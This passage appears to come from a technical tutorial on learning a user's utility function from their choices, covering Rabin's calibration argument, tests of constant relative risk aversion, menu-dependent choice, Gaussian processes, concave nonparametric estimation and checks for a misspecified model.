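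According to the theorem, someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever their wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explains that refusing the first bet at every level of wealth means the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as wealth rises, and these declines compound.

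1. Because they refuse the bet, a gain of $110 adds at most r.
2. Under a concave function, the last $100 of that gain holds at most 10/11 of its utility. The person would refuse the same bet if they were $110 richer, so the next $110 adds at most 10/11 of r, the next at most (10/11)² of r, and so on. All possible gains together add at most 11r.
3. In the other direction, the utility of $100 rises by at least a tenth for every $200 lost. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least 2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2r.

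Wakker's example of a $1 discount on a small gamble implies that a user with savings of $100,000 and an exponent of about −19 over total wealth would refuse to risk $3,600 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

Rabin's argument does not require knowing how a person would bet at every level of wealth. Suppose we assume only that someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 when their wealth is below $350,000, and that their utility is not convex above that. At a wealth of $340,000, they would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

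*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises a different reply, by Cox and Sadiraj, that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. For example, a person whose utility is a power function of gains can be cautious about a $10 gamble and proportionally just as cautious about a $10,000 one. Whether this still counts as expected utility theory is disputed, because the same final wealth can then have different utilities depending on where the person started. Using income instead of wealth also doesn't help if utility is exponential, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change an exponential user's choices. Rabin cites Hansson's example of a person with exponential utility who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. This person would prefer the $7 to a chance below roughly 40% of winning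 any prize, however large.

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion. Someone who gives losses more than twice the weight of gains turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but can accept a hundred such bets together, which have an average profit of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. Loss aversion probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Holt and Laury's subjects were cautious about gambles that could only win them money, and the median American in the survey by Chapman and colleagues gave losses and gains about equal weight.

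Giving up expected utility may not solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general theories that don't use expected utility. When the stakes are modest, a learner should measure outcomes as gains and losses, and it should not use the resulting curve for decisions about the user's life savings.

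### Does one coefficient fit a person?

A learner can test whether constant relative risk aversion is a reasonable assumption within a limited range of stakes. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) assumes only that the user maximises expected utility with a smooth, increasing, concave function. The smallest variation in the coefficient of relative risk aversion that could explain the user's choices is then calculated.

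The method uses decisions about how to divide a budget between two assets, each of which pays out in a different one of two possible events. Suppose the events are equally likely and the second asset costs twice as much per dollar of payout. A user who buys payouts of $40 from the first and $20 from the second must value an extra dollar twice as much at $20 as at $40. Relative risk aversion is the rate at which the logarithm of this marginal value falls as the logarithm of money rises, so it must average ln 2/ln 2 = 1 between $20 and $40. If the same user, with a larger budget and the same prices, buys payouts of $400 and $100, the average between $100 and $400 is ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. A power function has constant relative risk aversion, so none fits both decisions, and the user's relative risk aversion must vary by at least 0.5 between $20 and $400.

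With more decisions, linear programming finds the smallest possible gap between the highest and lowest coefficients. A gap of zero means a power or logarithmic function explains all the decisions.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand applied this to an experiment by Choi, Kariv and colleagues in which 1,182 Dutch adults each divided 25 budgets. To allow for mistakes, they assumed people could misperceive prices. Their program minimised a weighted combination of the gap and the squared errors. The table shows how the results depend on the weight given to closing the gap.

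| Weight on closing the gap | Median lowest coefficient | Median highest coefficient | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

One coefficient fits most people if the learner accepts larger errors. The average error was about 21% of the price when nearly all the weight was on keeping errors small, and 28% when nearly all was on closing the gap. The power formula therefore accounts for only a small part of the misfit. Even a very flexible concave function fits only with errors of around 21%. These could come from careless clicks on the budget line or from people not maximising expected utility.

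A constant coefficient may still fail over a wider range of stakes, as it did for the average choices in Holt and Laury's experiment.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The choice rule can be wrong even if the utility function is right. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. They then add a third option, the same London trip without the coffee. If 40% now choose London with coffee, the logit rule cannot explain the increase, because under that rule a new option can only draw people away from the other two and leaves the ratio between them at 7 to 3.

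People with stable preferences can still change their choices in this way. In the model that De Peuter and colleagues build on, a person has only a rough sense of how good each option is, and also compares the options attribute by attribute, with some errors. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and the person treats this as evidence that the version with coffee is a good option. A learner that ignores this effect would overestimate how much the person likes London.

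De Peuter and colleagues fitted several models to four sets of human choices and measured misfit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the observed choices higher probabilities. Their best model had 6% less misfit than the standard logit rule for hotels, 5% less for the shapes of voting districts and 4% less for rental properties. For cars, the best model was an earlier one in which the weights on attributes shift with the average attributes of the options shown, but it improved on the logit rule by less than 2%.

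The hotel and property menus were designed to provoke these effects, so the gains on ordinary menus may be smaller. A learner can avoid decoys by offering only two options at a time, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The voting-district data consisted entirely of pairs, and the logit rule still fitted them less well.

### Richer families and mixtures

The most direct remedy is to add the missing parameter. A learner could model the satiated user with u(x) = min(x, b)^a, where a is the exponent and b is the satiation point. From the small-stakes questions, it would learn that a is close to 1 and that b is probably about $80 or more, but almost nothing else about b. Its prediction for the $1,000 gamble would then depend on its prior over b, since a user with an exponent of 1 takes the sure $45 only if b is below $90. However, the learner could identify which question to ask next.

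Each parameter added to the form needs informative questions of its own. The questions must include large stakes to reveal a satiation point, gambles with varied odds to reveal distorted probabilities, and possible losses to reveal loss aversion. More parameters also make it more likely that a change in one will offset a change in another.

A learner can instead keep several families of utility functions, each with a short formula, and assign a probability to each family. It updates these probabilities using the likelihood of the user's choices under each family, averaged over the prior on that family's parameters. One well-chosen question can distinguish power from exponential utility, such as the earlier choice between a sure $200 and a 50% chance of $1,000.

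Mixing families has little downside if one of them is nearly right, but it offers no protection if none is. The satiated user's choices up to $80 fit a power function with an exponent of 1 and an exponential function with a very large c. Both predict that the user will gamble on the $1,000.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. It treats the utilities of any set of outcomes as jointly normal, with stronger correlation between the utilities of closer outcomes. Knowing the utility of $50 therefore helps a lot in estimating the utility of $55 and less in estimating the utility of $90. The mean function of the process can be a familiar formula, and the data determine how far the estimate departs from it.

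Gu and colleagues tested this method with simulated users whose utilities ran from 0 to 1. In one test, the true function was a power function with an exponent of 0.7. An exponential function fitted to four exact points on the curve had a typical error of 0.024, and fitting it to seven points did not reduce the error. A Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.0013 with four points and 0.0005 with seven, even though its mean function, based on a square root, was also wrong. The exponential function's error came from choosing the wrong family, since fitting a power function would have recovered the curve exactly.

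The advantage was much smaller with real people. Gu and colleagues took utility points that other researchers had elicited from 48 people, fitted each method to some of the points, and used it to predict the rest.

| Method | Mean squared error, losses | Mean squared error, gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.00089 | 0.000074 |
| Straight lines between points | 0.00097 | 0.000082 |
| Power function | 0.0015 | 0.00011 |
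| Exponential function | 0.0017 | 0.00011 |

The Gaussian process had a squared error about 40% lower than the power function's for losses and a third lower for gains. But straight lines did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from dropping the power function rather than from using a Gaussian process.

The process had a clearer advantage with several attributes. In a study of 22 students who rated courses on interest, teaching quality and grades, its mean squared error for held-out average ratings was 0.0017, compared with 0.0056 for the better of two fits of a formula with a power function for each attribute. But these ratings were averaged over all the students, and one student's ratings would be noisier.

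Gu and colleagues' method needs points on the utility curve, and each point may take several choices to locate. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes versions that learn directly from the choices, including one for users who cannot tell apart options with nearly equal utilities. The posterior is then generally not normal, so the learner has to approximate it or sample from it.

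A Gaussian process also provides an estimate of uncertainty, but this estimate can be misleading. In Gu and colleagues' method, its width depends on how far the known points depart from the mean function. The satiated user's points up to $80 lie exactly on a straight line. If the mean function is also a straight line, the points don't depart from it, and the estimated uncertainty at $1,000 is as small as it was with the power function. The basic method also doesn't require utility to increase with money, so the estimated curve can dip where data are scarce.

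### Increasing and concave, with no other formula

Chen and Liu assume only that utility is increasing, concave and not too steep. Their method treats the utility of every payoff that appears in a question as a separate unknown. It finds the utilities and the size of the user's errors that together make the observed choices most probable, then joins the utilities with straight lines. The optimization problem has no misleading local peaks, so standard software can solve it reliably.

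Estimating utility at each payoff level instead of assuming a formula takes more questions. With N payoff levels and K questions, the error bound is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/N and the other to √(N/K). More payoff levels capture the curve's shape better but leave fewer answers for each level. The bound shrinks fastest, as K^(−1/3), when N grows as the cube root of K. Halving the bound then takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for a correct formula with a fixed number of parameters.

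In Chen and Liu's simulations, assuming that utility was increasing and concave reduced the number of questions needed for a given accuracy. Fixing the size of the user's mistakes at a wrong value left an error in the estimate that hardly shrank, even after 5,000 questions. Using 1,000 questions that were not varied enough to separate all the payoffs gave about the same accuracy as using 500 to 600 sufficiently varied ones.

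Chen and Liu did not compare their method with a fitted power or exponential function. Their simulated user had exponential utility, so a learner that guessed the right family would have needed to estimate only c and the size of the user's errors. The user was also extremely erratic and would have chosen $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Measured relative to the user's errors, the true utility curve rises by only 0.1 in total, and after 1,000 well-varied questions the estimate was still off by as much as 0.15. Part of that gap is in the estimate of the user's precision rather than the shape of the curve, and a more consistent person would need far fewer questions. Even so, few users would answer enough questions for the method to replace a good formula.

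### Checks a learner can run

The simplest check is to hold back some of the user's choices, fit the formula to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-back choices. When the learner asked the exponential user about both gambles, it estimated an exponent of 0.26. With that exponent, the formula predicts that the user will take a sure $38 over a 50% chance of $100 about 96% of the time, but the user takes it half the time. If the user took it in only five of ten held-back choices, the learner should suspect that the formula is wrong, because the fitted model gives a count that low a probability of about 1 in 30,000.

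Held-back choices can only test the kinds of question the learner has already asked. The satiated user's choices would pass every test with stakes up to $80, so the learner should ask a few questions at higher stakes before making a recommendation about larger sums. It can also estimate the parameters separately from small-stakes and large-stakes choices. For the exponential user, the two estimated exponents would be 0.72 and 0.26, and more data would not make them equal.

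A learner can get a warning that the assumed form is wrong by including a candidate that means "none of these". The simplest version gives every option the same probability, as if the user chose by tossing a coin. Suppose the learner gives this candidate a prior probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among the four exponents. After the satiated user's hundred small-stakes choices, the candidate's probability falls to about 0.2%. When the user then takes the $45 over the 50% chance of $1,000, it rises to almost 100%, because all the exponents that fitted the earlier choices gave this choice a probability of nearly zero.

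A jump that large on one answer is risky, since the user might have clicked the wrong button. If the learner also allows a 1% chance of such a mistake on every question, the probability of "none of these" rises to only about 9% after the first surprising answer, then to about 83% if the user makes the same choice again.

Comparing the formula with a coin toss detects only serious failures, because a formula that predicts 80% where the user's true rate is 70% is still better than a coin toss. To catch smaller errors, the learner can check whether a flexible curve, such as a Gaussian process or Chen and Liu's concave function, predicts new choices better than the formula does. If it does, the learner can use the curve within the range of stakes already tested and ask more questions before going beyond that range.
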